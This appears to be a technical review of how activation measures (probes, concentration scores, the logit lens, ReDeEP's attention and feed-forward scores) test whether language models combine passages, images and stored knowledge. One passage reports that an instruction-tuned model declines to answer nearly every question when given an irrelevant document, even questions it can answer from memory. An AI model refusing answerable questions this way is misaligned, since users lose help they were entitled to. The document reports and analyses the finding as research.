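# What activation patterns can and cannot show about how well a language model combines information from different sources

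## What it means to combine sources, and where researchers look for it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting a piece and appending it to the text. It can draw on parametric knowledge, which is learned in training and stored in its weights, and on contextual knowledge, which is supplied in the prompt. Many working systems rely heavily on the prompt, using a search component to fetch passages from a document collection and place them there (retrieval-augmented generation). Some models also take images. Here, a source means any distinct origin of information that the answer could draw on, whether a passage, an image or the weights.

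People usually judge how well a model combines its sources by reading its answers. But a model can reach a right answer by joining two passages, by drawing on only one of them, or by using neither and reproducing what it learned in training. To try to tell these cases apart, some researchers look at activations, the numbers that each part of the network computes while it processes an input. Whether that works depends largely on what "combine" means.

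### One question and its variants

A model might be given two short passages about invented lighthouses. In passage A, Ilse Varga designed the Marrick lighthouse and Tomas Reke designed the Dunsey lighthouse. In passage B, Varga was born in Lisbon and Reke in Oslo. The question is which city the designer of the Marrick lighthouse was born in. The answer is Lisbon, and finding it requires both passages because A contains no cities and B contains no lighthouses.

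Passage B needs to mention Reke as well as Varga, because otherwise a model could answer "Lisbon" simply as the only city mentioned. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, called this shortcut disconnected reasoning: the model handles each fact separately and merges the results by some trivial rule. Their test runs the model twice, deleting a different one of the two supporting facts each time, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model didn't need to connect the facts. XLNet, a large model of the time, scored about 72 points on the question set HotpotQA, and only about 18 of those came from connecting facts. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) had already reported locating the answers to more than half the questions in HotpotQA and a similar set, WikiHop, by looking at one sentence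 at a time. These scores are old, but question sets still have to be designed to prevent the shortcut. *HopWeaver* (2025), a system that writes two-document questions automatically, has an explicit rule that one document must not be enough to answer the question.

Small changes to the lighthouse question change what the answer depends on.

| Variant | What changes | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
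| Two passages | Nothing | A and B together |
| One passage | A also gives Varga's birthplace | A alone |
| Memory | The question is about the architect of the Sydney Opera House | The weights |
| Passages plus memory | The question asks for the country of birth | A, B and the knowledge that Lisbon is in Portugal |
| Conflict | A passage gives that architect a false birthplace | Whichever source the model follows |

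Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used fictional people and cities in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* so that no model could have memorised the answers.

### Selecting, adding and depending jointly

In the conflict variant, where the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model selects one source. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) studies this choice with passages that, for example, place Elkhorn Ridge in the Americas when it is in Antarctica. The model either copies the passage or recalls what it learned, and the answer contains nothing from the other source. A measure of how much a model relies on its prompt or its memory therefore measures selection, even if it is described as measuring "integration".

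A model can instead add contributions together, as Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe in *Summing Up the Facts*, using Pythia-2.8b's completion of "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some components respond to the word "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Rome and Italy. Others respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Both groups raise Italy's score, and it ends up highest, although many of the components could not have produced it alone. Each group's contribution would have been much the same without the other.

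The lighthouse question cannot be solved that way, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *s* be the model's score for Lisbon minus its score for Oslo. Swap the two designers in passage A and the right answer becomes Oslo. Swap the birthplaces in passage B instead and it is again Oslo. Swap both and it is Lisbon. Suppose *s* were the sum of one number that depends only on A and another that depends only on B. Then

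*s*(no swap) + *s*(both swapped) = *s*(A swapped) + *s*(B swapped).

A model that answers all four versions correctly needs the left side to be positive and the right side to be negative, which no sum of separate contributions can produce. Passage A's contribution must depend on the content of passage B, and from here on "integration" means this joint dependence. The Colosseum case also shows that a wrong answer after one source is removed is weaker evidence of integration than it seems, because an additive model can fail that way too. Swapping the sources' contents is a stronger test than removing a source.

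Published definitions are looser. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, call memory and context complementary when neither is sufficient and the final answer is the union of the two partial answers, but a union could come from two independent lookups. In one task from *Task Matters* (2025), the model receives a passage that contradicts its memory and must report both views, which requires access to two sources but no reasoning across them. A scenario in *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024) is closer to the lighthouse case, because the passage holds part of what the question needs and the model must supply the rest from memory. Two papers that report on "knowledge integration" can therefore have measured quite different things.

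### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from input to prediction. Almost all current language models are transformers, which share the steps below.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a long vector of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

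*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)
*h*(next) = *h′* + FeedForward(*h′*)

The attention part consists of many attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and copies over a weighted mixture of their information. It cannot read from later positions. So if passage A comes before passage B in the prompt, activations at A's tokens cannot reflect anything in B, and the model can combine the two only at B's tokens or later.

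The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that it merges items that attention heads have brought together, as when "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" become one landmark, and recalls associated facts from the weights. This description doesn't establish a strict division in which heads only fetch information and feed-forward layers do all the combining.

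That division does not always hold. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on strings of symbols containing five two-step chains like the one from lighthouse to designer to city. In the lighthouse example, the first layer would link each item to the one it follows from, so that "Varga" carries a trace of "Marrick". The second layer would use that trace to match the question's "Marrick" to "Varga", and copy "Varga". The third layer would repeat the process with "Varga" and retrieve "Lisbon". When the researchers skipped the feed-forward layers, accuracy barely changed, so the attention heads had done the combining. This is a toy network, and the variant that combines passages with memory would presumably look different, but the result shows that joint dependence does not always arise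 in the same part of a network.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. This happens at every position, but only the probabilities at the last position determine the next token.

Researchers can record the residual stream after each layer, each attention head's weights and output, the values inside the feed-forward layers, and the final probabilities. For a 60-token prompt in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the residual stream alone yields nearly eight million values. Every activation measure is therefore a drastic summary, and researchers have to choose what to keep.

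How well a model can combine facts in one pass, without writing out its steps, varies widely. Balesni and colleagues found that models failed completely to combine two fictional facts learned from separate training documents, though Llama 3 8B Instruct had some success when both facts were in the prompt. With one fictional fact and one real one, it reached roughly 20% accuracy. Newer models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) tested chains of real facts and measured 9.7% accuracy for GPT-4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, the latter with meaningless filler tokens after the question to give the model more room to compute. The kind of fact also matters. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* found that the best models combined facts they knew in 80% of cases when the intermediate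 answer was a country, but in 5% when it was a year.

### Two reading instruments

The logit lens is the simplest way to make an activation readable. It applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the network ended there, and produces a ranking of tokens. On the lighthouse question, we would hope to see "Varga" rise in the middle layers and "Lisbon" later. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model trained on two-step questions. By layer 5, the intermediate entity already had a high probability at the word for the first relation.

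The lens assumes that intermediate vectors are in the format the output matrix expects, but often they are not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer to match the model's final prediction. Barez and colleagues note that this correction can skip over intermediate steps, so it could miss "Varga", which is an intermediate step.

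Mutual information is a statistical quantity and needs many inputs rather than one. It measures, usually in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is what remains once X is known. It is zero when the two are independent. Take the four versions of the lighthouse passages, equally often. Whether the answer is Lisbon or Oslo is then worth one bit. Passage A on its own supplies zero bits about it, because the designer could have been born in either city, and passage B on its own also supplies zero. Together they supply the whole bit. Information theorists call this synergy, and speak of redundancy when each variable already carries the same information by itself.

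Mutual information can also be measured between activations, such as the outputs of two heads. It is symmetric and does not show whether one affects the other, so two heads that never exchange anything will share information if both respond to the length of the prompt. Researchers must also estimate it from limited samples, and when the vectors contain thousands of numbers, they usually compress the data first.

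### Four claims

An activation measure may be asked to support any of four claims about the lighthouse question, and they differ in strength.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that one can tell from the activations that the designer is Varga. The logit lens can support this claim, and so can a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that a model encodes something, but not that the model uses it. An activation vector can contain leftover information that no later layer uses.

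To claim that a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. In a simple case, Lincroft and colleagues took the activation at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into a prompt about the Colosseum, and the predicted city changed from Rome to Paris. Such a change is good evidence of use, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

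Both passages can affect the answer without being combined, because their effects may simply add, as in the Colosseum sentence. The model combines them only if the effect of changing Varga's role in passage A depends on what passage B says about birthplaces. A statistical interaction between activations is at most a hint of this, since it might play no part in producing the answer.

The last claim is that the model combines the information well. *Back Attention* (2025) shows that this claim can be false even when the others are true. On 568 two-step questions, the models gave the correct final answer 52.3% of the time and the intermediate entity 42.4% of the time, which is like answering "Varga" when asked for a city. In those cases, the first fact was present and clearly drove the output, but the answer was wrong.

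Better measurement cannot close this last gap, because whether an answer is correct depends on something outside the activations. Suppose passage B is mistaken and Varga was born in Oslo. A model that answers "Lisbon" is faithful to its passages but wrong about the world. An examiner who checks the answer against the passages will mark it right, while one who checks it against the facts will mark it wrong. Both are marking the same run, so a number computed from its activations alone cannot agree with both of them. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that the difference between correct and incorrect use of a concept has to rest on something sufficiently independent of what seems correct to whoever is using it. For a language model, that something is an answer key, a trusted document or, in the case of perplexity, a reference text that the model predicts. A probe trained to recognise right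 answers also depends on an outside standard, since a person first had to label which answers were right.

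## The shape of activations and what a classifier can read from them

When a model is about to answer the lighthouse question, the residual stream at the last token is a list of thousands of numbers. To learn where the answer comes from, researchers usually either use a formula to measure how unevenly the numbers are spread or train a probe on many such lists and see what it can predict. Most of this work concerns knowledge conflicts between a passage and the model's memory.

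### Measuring how concentrated a vector is

Take a vector *h* with *d* entries whose mean is *m*. Kurtosis compares the fourth powers of the entries' distances from the mean with the square of their variance:

Kurtosis(*h*) = mean of (*hᵢ* − *m*)⁴ ÷ [mean of (*hᵢ* − *m*)²]²

The fourth power gives extreme entries enormous weight, so kurtosis is high when a distribution has heavy tails. A normal distribution scores 3.

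The Hoyer index compares two measures of a vector's size. L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and L2 is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Hoyer(*h*) = (√*d* − L1/L2) ÷ (√*d* − 1)

It is 0 when all entries have the same absolute size and 1 when only one entry differs from zero. The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, treats the absolute sizes as incomes. With the sizes sorted from the smallest, *a₁*, to the largest, *a_d*,

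Gini(*h*) = Σ (2*i* − *d* − 1)*aᵢ* ÷ (*d* Σ *aᵢ*)

It is 0 when all the sizes are equal and comes close to 1 when one entry has nearly everything.

The literature on knowledge conflicts calls all three "skewness", but in statistics that word means asymmetry, which none of them measures. A vector with eight entries shows the difference.

| Entries | Ordinary skewness | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
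| Four 1s and four −1s | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the 1s becomes 20 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| One of the −1s also becomes −20 | 0 | 3.9 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

In the bottom row, the two large entries balance each other, so ordinary skewness returns to zero while the other scores stay high. "Concentration" is a better name than "skewness" for what those other scores measure.

The top and middle rows differ in only one of their eight entries, and that outlier raises the Hoyer index from 0 to 0.81. Longer vectors are only somewhat less sensitive. If 4,095 entries have size 1 and one has size 100, the index is still about 0.46. Trained transformers often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, so a difference in scores between two groups of prompts could come from a handful of them. An easy check is to delete the largest few coordinates and recompute the scores.

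A concentration score also doesn't show which coordinates are large. Shuffling the entries leaves all three scores unchanged, so a vector that leads to "Lisbon" can have the same scores as one that leads to "Oslo". The choice of axes also affects the score. The vector (1, 1) has a Hoyer index of 0, but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (√2, 0) and the index is 1. The rotation doesn't change the information in the vector, and an ordinary linear probe could do equally well before and after. Concentration is therefore a poor measure of how much information a vector carries, let alone how many sources that information came from.

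### Conflict and source choice in the residual stream

The idea that concentration reveals which source a model uses comes from Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They tested Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B on three question sets, NQSwap, Macnoise and ConflictQA. They first asked the model each question without a passage and recorded the answer it gave from memory. Then they supplied a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer.

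Their first experiment tested whether a probe could tell the two kinds of passage apart. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the answer. In Llama3-8B, the probe's accuracy was no better than chance in the early layers, began to rise at around layer 8, and peaked at about 90% near layer 14. They repeated the training with 20 random seeds, and they used different questions for training and testing so that the probe could not succeed by memorising particular questions.

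To measure the shape of the activations, Zhao and colleagues kept only the prompts with a contradicting passage and sorted them by whether the model gave the passage's answer or the one it remembered. From layer 20 to layer 30 of Llama3-8B, the residual stream was significantly more concentrated when the model followed the passage. Llama2-7B showed the same pattern from layer 17, and the other two question sets gave similar results. A second probe, trained to predict which answer the model would give, was most accurate at around layers 16 and 17. The researchers infer that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. That order is plausible, but a peak in accuracy only shows where a linear classifier can best predict the answer. The model may have chosen earlier, in a form that such a classifier can't easily read.

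Neither L1 nor L2 differed significantly between the groups, although the Hoyer index did, and it depends only on these two norms and *d*, which is fixed. This can happen if vectors vary a lot in overall length from one question to the next. Length cancels out of the ratio L1/L2, so a fairly small shift in the ratio can be detectable even when neither norm differs significantly.

*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper by much the same team, found that kurtosis in the residual stream diverged from layer 19 onward. Like the original study, it found no distinct difference in the outputs of either the attention or the feed-forward parts. Each layer adds these outputs to the stream, so the change in the stream's shape probably builds up over many additions. The paper presented the pattern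 as an empirical observation and left the reasons for future work.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Each question's group depended on the model's answer, so the groups contain different questions. A model presumably answers from memory more often for facts it has learned well. If these facts also produce less concentrated vectors, the pattern would appear even if concentration had no direct connection with the choice of source.

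Some evidence supports that second link. In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the last hidden state, the vector at the final layer and final prompt token. One of their measures is Top-*k* Energy, the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest *k*% of coordinates. When a passage contradicted what Qwen2.5-3B had learned, the Hoyer index rose by about 0.04 and Top-5% Energy by about 0.06. But concentration also rose with harder mathematics problems, with more answer options, and as the context grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Adding answer options also lengthens the prompt, so those last two effects may not be fully separate. Jin and colleagues suggest that training gives familiar inputs a more spread-out representation.

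They also trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial set of facts and rules for combining them. This experiment is more relevant to integration.

| Type of question | Accuracy | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised facts | 81% | 29.6% |
| Familiar kinds of combination | 63% | 29.8% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of combination | 38% | 30.1% |

Concentration was highest where the network combined facts worst, the opposite of what we would expect from a score for good integration. But the differences are tiny, and smaller networks showed no clear trend, so I wouldn't conclude much from this result.

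Familiarity doesn't fully explain the 2024 results. Jin and colleagues found the effect mainly in the final layer and describe it as weaker and less consistent in earlier layers, whereas the 2024 pattern ran through layers 20 to 30 of a 32-layer model. The companion paper also reports that editing activations at layer 15 to favour the passage made later layers more concentrated, while editing them to favour memory had the opposite effect. This comparison holds the questions fixed, but the edit adds and removes features taken from the two groups, so it could also introduce the shape of those groups' activations. A gentler version would keep the question and passage the same, vary only an instruction about which source to trust, and compare runs of equal length and confidence.

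Another difficulty is that a probe for conflict may instead be detecting that a passage reads strangely. NQSwap replaces the answer in a real passage with something of the same type. For example, a passage about Jørn Utzon, the architect of the Sydney Opera House, might place his birth in Nairobi but otherwise describe a Danish childhood. The altered sentence is false, but it also fits badly with the surrounding text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older results that suggest the writing matters. Models kept to their memory 47% of the time in the study that substituted answers, and followed the passage 96% of the time in the one that used fluent counter-evidence. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, but the studies are three years apart, so changes in the models could account for part of it.

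Four kinds of passage would separate conflict from oddness.

| Passage | Contradicts memory | Reads oddly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, fact the model knows | No | No |
| Substituted answer, fact the model knows | Yes | Yes |
| Substituted answer, fact the model never learned | No | Yes |
| Fluent false text, fact the model knows | Yes | No |

On NQSwap, a probe learns from the top two rows, where conflict and oddness always occur together. A probe that learned to detect conflict should then respond to the fluent false text, while one that learned to detect oddness should respond to the substitution in an unknown fact. Zhao and colleagues found the same trend on ConflictQA, which comes from the study with fluent counter-evidence. This counts against the idea that the probes detect only oddness. However, probes trained separately on each question set could learn different cues. Training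 a probe on one set and testing it on the other would be more convincing.

All of this also depends on knowing what the model believes. An answer the model gives once, without a passage, may be a guess, and a passage that contradicts a guess creates no real conflict. *Task Matters* is stricter and counts an answer as a belief only if the model gives it under every wording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives.

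Even if all these checks succeeded, the result would be about source selection, not integration. If concentration does track whether a model follows its prompt, it could be just as high when the model joins the two lighthouse passages as when it picks "Lisbon" from passage B and happens to be right, because both answers come from the prompt. A test for integration would have to compare vectors from runs that pass the swapping test with vectors from runs that fail it, on prompts of the same length. The companion paper lists multi-hop questions among the cases it leaves untested.

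### Trying a conflict probe on new material

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) provides the kind of transfer test that NQSwap probes need. It studies automated fact-checking, in which a model first splits a text into short claims. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 176 biographies, each with one year altered, and told it to correct anything it knew to be wrong. The model restored the original year from memory in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. Both groups of claims came from the same kind of text and instruction, which removes some of the differences a probe could use to tell them apart.

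Yen then measured the AUC of a probe trained only on NQSwap. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random restored claim above a random copied one, and chance is 0.5. The AUC at the last layer was 0.98, which looks like strong evidence that the probe had found a general conflict signal.

To check, Yen scored the same claims along 1,000 random directions in activation space. At the last layer, the middle 95% of these directions had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91. If two groups of vectors lie far apart for any reason, many random directions will partly separate them, and whether the AUC is near 0.9 or near 0.1 depends only on which way the direction points. Yen thinks something like this is a plausible explanation but did not test it.

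After correction for the 21 layers examined, only the last layer did better than the random directions, and only under two of the three ways of drawing them. The AUC also depended heavily on the layer, and was 0.53 at layer 22. Probes trained directly on the claims scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on restored versus copied years at every layer, but they also scored 1.00 on a control that separated only two versions of the biographies. When groups are this easy to tell apart, a high score is weak evidence of what the probe detects.

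At the last layer, the NQSwap probe is probably doing more than telling recall from copying, because it reached at most 0.70 when Yen compared recalled with copied material in texts without a conflict. However, the content of the claims differed between these comparisons, and the last layer might just reflect the next token. A separate model that compared each claim with its source text, without using any activations, reached 0.998. Yen notes that the task is almost trivial for such a model, but the result shows that comparing the texts directly sometimes works better than using activations.

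This probably doesn't undermine the 90% figure from 2024 itself. That probe was tested on new questions from its own question set, which avoids an error Yen found in his own pipeline, where the two versions of an example could end up on opposite sides of the split. At layer 8, this error lowered accuracy to 24%, compared with 56% under a proper split. Yen's results do affect how the 90% figure should be interpreted. A probe that works on held-out questions from NQSwap detects something that distinguishes the passages in NQSwap, but calling it a conflict signal requires evidence from elsewhere. Yen recommends reporting results for all layers, a matched comparison, random directions and a probe trained on the new material. Repeating the procedure on a network with random weights would be a further check.

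### Passages that help, distract or have nothing to do with the question

In ordinary retrieval, the usual problem is a useless passage rather than a false one. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four question sets. A question was "easy" for a model if the model could answer it without a document and "hard" if it couldn't. Yeh and Li then added a relevant document, a distracting one on a similar topic that didn't help, or a random one retrieved for another question. They recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token and measured how far it moved from its position without a document.

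Random documents moved it most, even though relevant documents bring in the most useful information. Gemma3-27B's answers on TriviaQA, one of the question sets, suggest why.

| Document | Easy: correct | Easy: declined to answer | Hard: correct | Hard: declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 98.1% |

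When given a random document, the model almost always declined to answer, even when it could answer from memory. The base version of Gemma, which had not been trained to follow instructions, got 89.4% of the easy questions right with a random document, and its hidden states showed hardly any drift. So the large drift seems to mark the start of a refusal. This fits with Yeh and Li's choice to measure at the last prompt token, where the model prepares the first word of its reply.

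Relevant documents barely moved the hidden state. Yeh and Li conclude that such documents mostly confirm what the model already knows, and that on hard questions they often fail to influence it enough. I find the second conclusion hard to reconcile with the table. By definition, the model got none of the hard questions right without a document, but it got 65.2% right with a relevant one, so a small movement in the hidden state accompanied a very large change in the answers.

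Their own probes show that a document can shift activations only a short distance and still leave information that a classifier can read. A linear probe could tell "no document" from "relevant document" almost perfectly, just as it could tell "no document" from "random document". But the average distance from the probe's dividing line differed. For Gemma on TriviaQA, it was 0.31 with relevant documents and 0.78 with random ones.

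The reverse happened when Yeh and Li mixed one relevant document with three distracting ones. The hidden states stayed close to those for the relevant document alone, and for Gemma on the question set NQ, a probe could distinguish the two only 62% of the time. But the share of correct answers on hard NQ questions fell from 62.1% to 47.8%, so the similarity that Yeh and Li read as stability came with noticeably worse answers.

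In the network's middle layers, activations for prompts with a relevant document were far from those for prompts without one, and in later layers they moved closer together. Yeh and Li take this to mean that later layers rely more on the model's memory than on the document. For easy questions, a simpler possible explanation is that the model is about to give the same answer with or without the document, so the vectors that produce its first word should be similar. Comparing only hard questions where the document changed the answer would help decide between these explanations.

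The design doesn't isolate integration. A document counted as relevant if it stated the answer or supplied only an intermediate fact that the model had to connect with other knowledge. The second type matches the passage-plus-memory variant of the lighthouse question. The labelling instructions called for separate labels for the two types, but the main comparisons pool them. Comparing them separately, with document length held constant, would be an easy way to test whether activations look different when the model uses a passage and memory together.

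### Conflicts between images, text and memory

Models that take images and reason at length can encounter more kinds of contradiction. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built examples in which exactly one pair of sources disagrees: image and memory, image and text, or text and memory. They collected more than 7,500 written reasoning chains from three models, two with 7 billion parameters and one with 11 billion.

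The paper distinguishes objective conflicts, which are in the input, from effective conflicts, which appear while the model reasons. A contradictory input doesn't always lead to an effective conflict. Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the reasoning chains contained one. Another language model marked the stretches of reasoning where the sources clashed, and Tang and colleagues trained probes to predict these marks from the hidden state at each token.

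Their main result is an AUC between 93.2% and 98.8% for a linear probe. They used the highest score within each marked stretch, so the probe only had to respond strongly to one token in it. In the detailed breakdown, the probe did worse on individual tokens, missing 46.6% of those marked as conflicts and 67.1% of those marked as conflicts between image and memory. The token-level figures are the better guide for monitoring a model as it writes, because the marked stretches would not be available then.

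The signals were strongest around layer 20 in the smaller models and layer 39 in the larger one. When the researchers combined the predictions over a whole chain, they could also identify which pair of sources conflicted. They correctly identified 100% of the text-memory conflicts in two of the models, but the two types of conflict that involve an image were harder to tell apart. In R1-Onevision, one of the 7-billion-parameter models, 25.1% of the image-text conflicts were misclassified as image-memory conflicts.

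I'm wary of the perfect score because text-memory conflicts don't depend on anything in an image, so a classifier could recognise the kind of task without detecting a conflict. The reasoning chains also differ greatly in length, averaging 1,769 tokens for image-text conflicts and 239 for text-memory conflicts in the 11-billion-parameter model. And because the training labels came from the model's own written reasoning, a probe might respond to the way models phrase a contradiction, such as writing that the picture doesn't match the description. A tighter comparison would keep the image and question fixed, change one detail of the text so that it either agrees or disagrees with the picture, and test the probe before the model has written anything about the mismatch.

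## Scores that set attention heads against feed-forward layers

Probes and concentration scores treat an activation vector as a whole, but attention heads and feed-forward layers add to it separately. Attention brings in information from the passages, and earlier research found that feed-forward layers store many of the facts learned in training. If each did only that job, comparing their contributions would show whether an answer came from the passages or from training.

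In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this comparison to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contradicted the retrieved passages or made claims that the passages didn't support, and they studied cases where these passages were accurate and relevant. Most of their evidence comes from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that human annotators checked against the passages. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data.

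### How ReDeEP works

The external context score belongs to one attention head and one token of the response. ReDeEP looks at how much attention the head pays to each passage token and keeps the top 10%. It averages the final-layer vectors of those tokens into a single vector *e*, and then takes the cosine similarity between *e* and *xₙ*, the final-layer vector at the response token:

Context score = (*e* · *xₙ*) ÷ (|*e*| |*xₙ*|)

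This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The parametric knowledge score belongs to one feed-forward layer. ReDeEP applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before the layer and again just after it, which gives two probability distributions over the next token, *p* and *q*. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

Knowledge score = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*), where *mᵢ* = (*pᵢ* + *qᵢ*)/2

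The score is 0 if the layer leaves the prediction unchanged, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) if the two distributions have no tokens in common. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

ReDeEP then adds up the knowledge scores of some chosen layers, adds up the context scores of some chosen heads, and subtracts:

Hallucination score = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

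The weights α and β are positive, and the score for a response is the average over its tokens. A second version uses attention to match each longer chunk of the response with a chunk of the passage. A separate embedding model then measures their similarity, so the similarity doesn't come from the language model's activations.

### The evidence from Llama2-7B

Sun and colleagues first compared average scores for truthful and hallucinated responses. In Llama2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher context score on truthful responses. In the later feed-forward layers, the knowledge score was higher on hallucinated responses.

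They also used each head's weights to estimate how much it acts as a copying head, which raises the probability of the tokens it attends to. Across heads, this copying score correlated at 0.41 with the gap between truthful and hallucinated responses, and at 0.46 with how well the head's context score tracked truthfulness. Both correlations are moderate, and squaring them shows that copying accounts for about 17% and 21% of the variation between heads.

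Sun and colleagues tested whether a low context score means that the heads attended to the wrong text. They asked GPT-4o whether the stretch of passage with the most attention could expose the error in a hallucinated response, and GPT-4o judged that it could in 77.5% of cases. Since the model had usually attended to the right text and still written something false, the researchers conclude that the information gets lost after the heads retrieve it.

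To test causation, they replaced the attention scores of the 32 strongest copying heads with random noise on truthful responses and, in a separate run, multiplied the output of the five feed-forward layers most associated with hallucination by ten. As a control, they did the same to neighbouring heads and layers. Disturbing the selected components changed the probability of the truthful responses significantly more than disturbing their neighbours did. This shows that the selected components matter for truthful responses, but is weaker evidence about what causes false ones. Multiplying a layer's output by ten also takes the network far outside its normal range and amplifies everything the layer outputs, whether or not it came from memory.

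They also tried a gentler intervention during generation, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the selected feed-forward layers whenever a token's hallucination score crossed a threshold. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses somewhat more truthful than the ordinary ones.

On RAGTruth, the token version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.733 for Llama2-7B, and the chunk version reached 0.746. In the token version, the context score alone reached 0.723, close to the result for both scores combined, while the knowledge score alone reached 0.695. For Llama3-8B, the context score alone reached 0.734, the knowledge score alone reached 0.610, and the combination reached 0.752.

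### What the two scores respond to

Sun and colleagues describe their scores as intuitive proxies that may not be exact. This matters because a score can predict hallucinations without measuring which source the model used.

The result for 1,006 heads is less impressive than it sounds, because all the heads share the same final-layer vectors and differ only in which passage tokens they select. If truthful responses resemble the passage more than hallucinated ones do, nearly any selection of tokens would give the same result. An easy control would be to repeatedly select 10% of the passage tokens at random and count how often truthful responses still score higher than hallucinated ones.

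The final-layer vector also determines the next-token prediction, so a high context score may mean that the model is about to write something similar to what it predicted at some point in the passage. On the lighthouse question, a model about to write "Lisbon" would presumably score well, because passage B contains that word. But passage B also contains "Oslo", so a model that mixed up the two designers and was about to write "Oslo" could score just as well.

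The knowledge score has a more basic problem, which is easiest to see when the sources conflict. Suppose the model has stored Copenhagen as Jørn Utzon's birthplace, a false passage gives Nairobi, and these are the only two candidate answers.

| Copenhagen / Nairobi before the layer | After the layer | Shift in log-odds | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.85 towards Copenhagen | 0.021 nats |
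| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.85 towards Nairobi | 0.021 nats |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.999 / 0.001 | 2.31 towards Copenhagen | 0.002 nats |

In the top row, the midpoint distribution *m* is 0.6 and 0.4. The two sums in the formula come to 0.0204 and 0.0216, and their average is 0.021. Swapping the two cities doesn't change the result, so a layer that moves the prediction towards memory gets the same score as one that moves it towards the passage. The score measures how much a layer changes the prediction, but not the reason for the change.

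The knowledge score also partly measures how uncertain the model is. The layer in the bottom row shifts the log-odds almost three times as far towards the remembered answer, but its score is only a tenth as large because the model was already nearly certain. Models presumably hallucinate more when they are uncertain, so the score could predict hallucinations even if memory played no part in them.

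One of Sun and colleagues' own results fits this explanation. They found that truthful responses to questions Llama2-7B could also answer without any passages had lower knowledge scores than hallucinated responses. They take this as support for the idea that too much parametric knowledge causes hallucinations, but the model certainly has the answers to these questions in memory. If memory and passage agree, the prediction may settle early and leave the later layers little to change.

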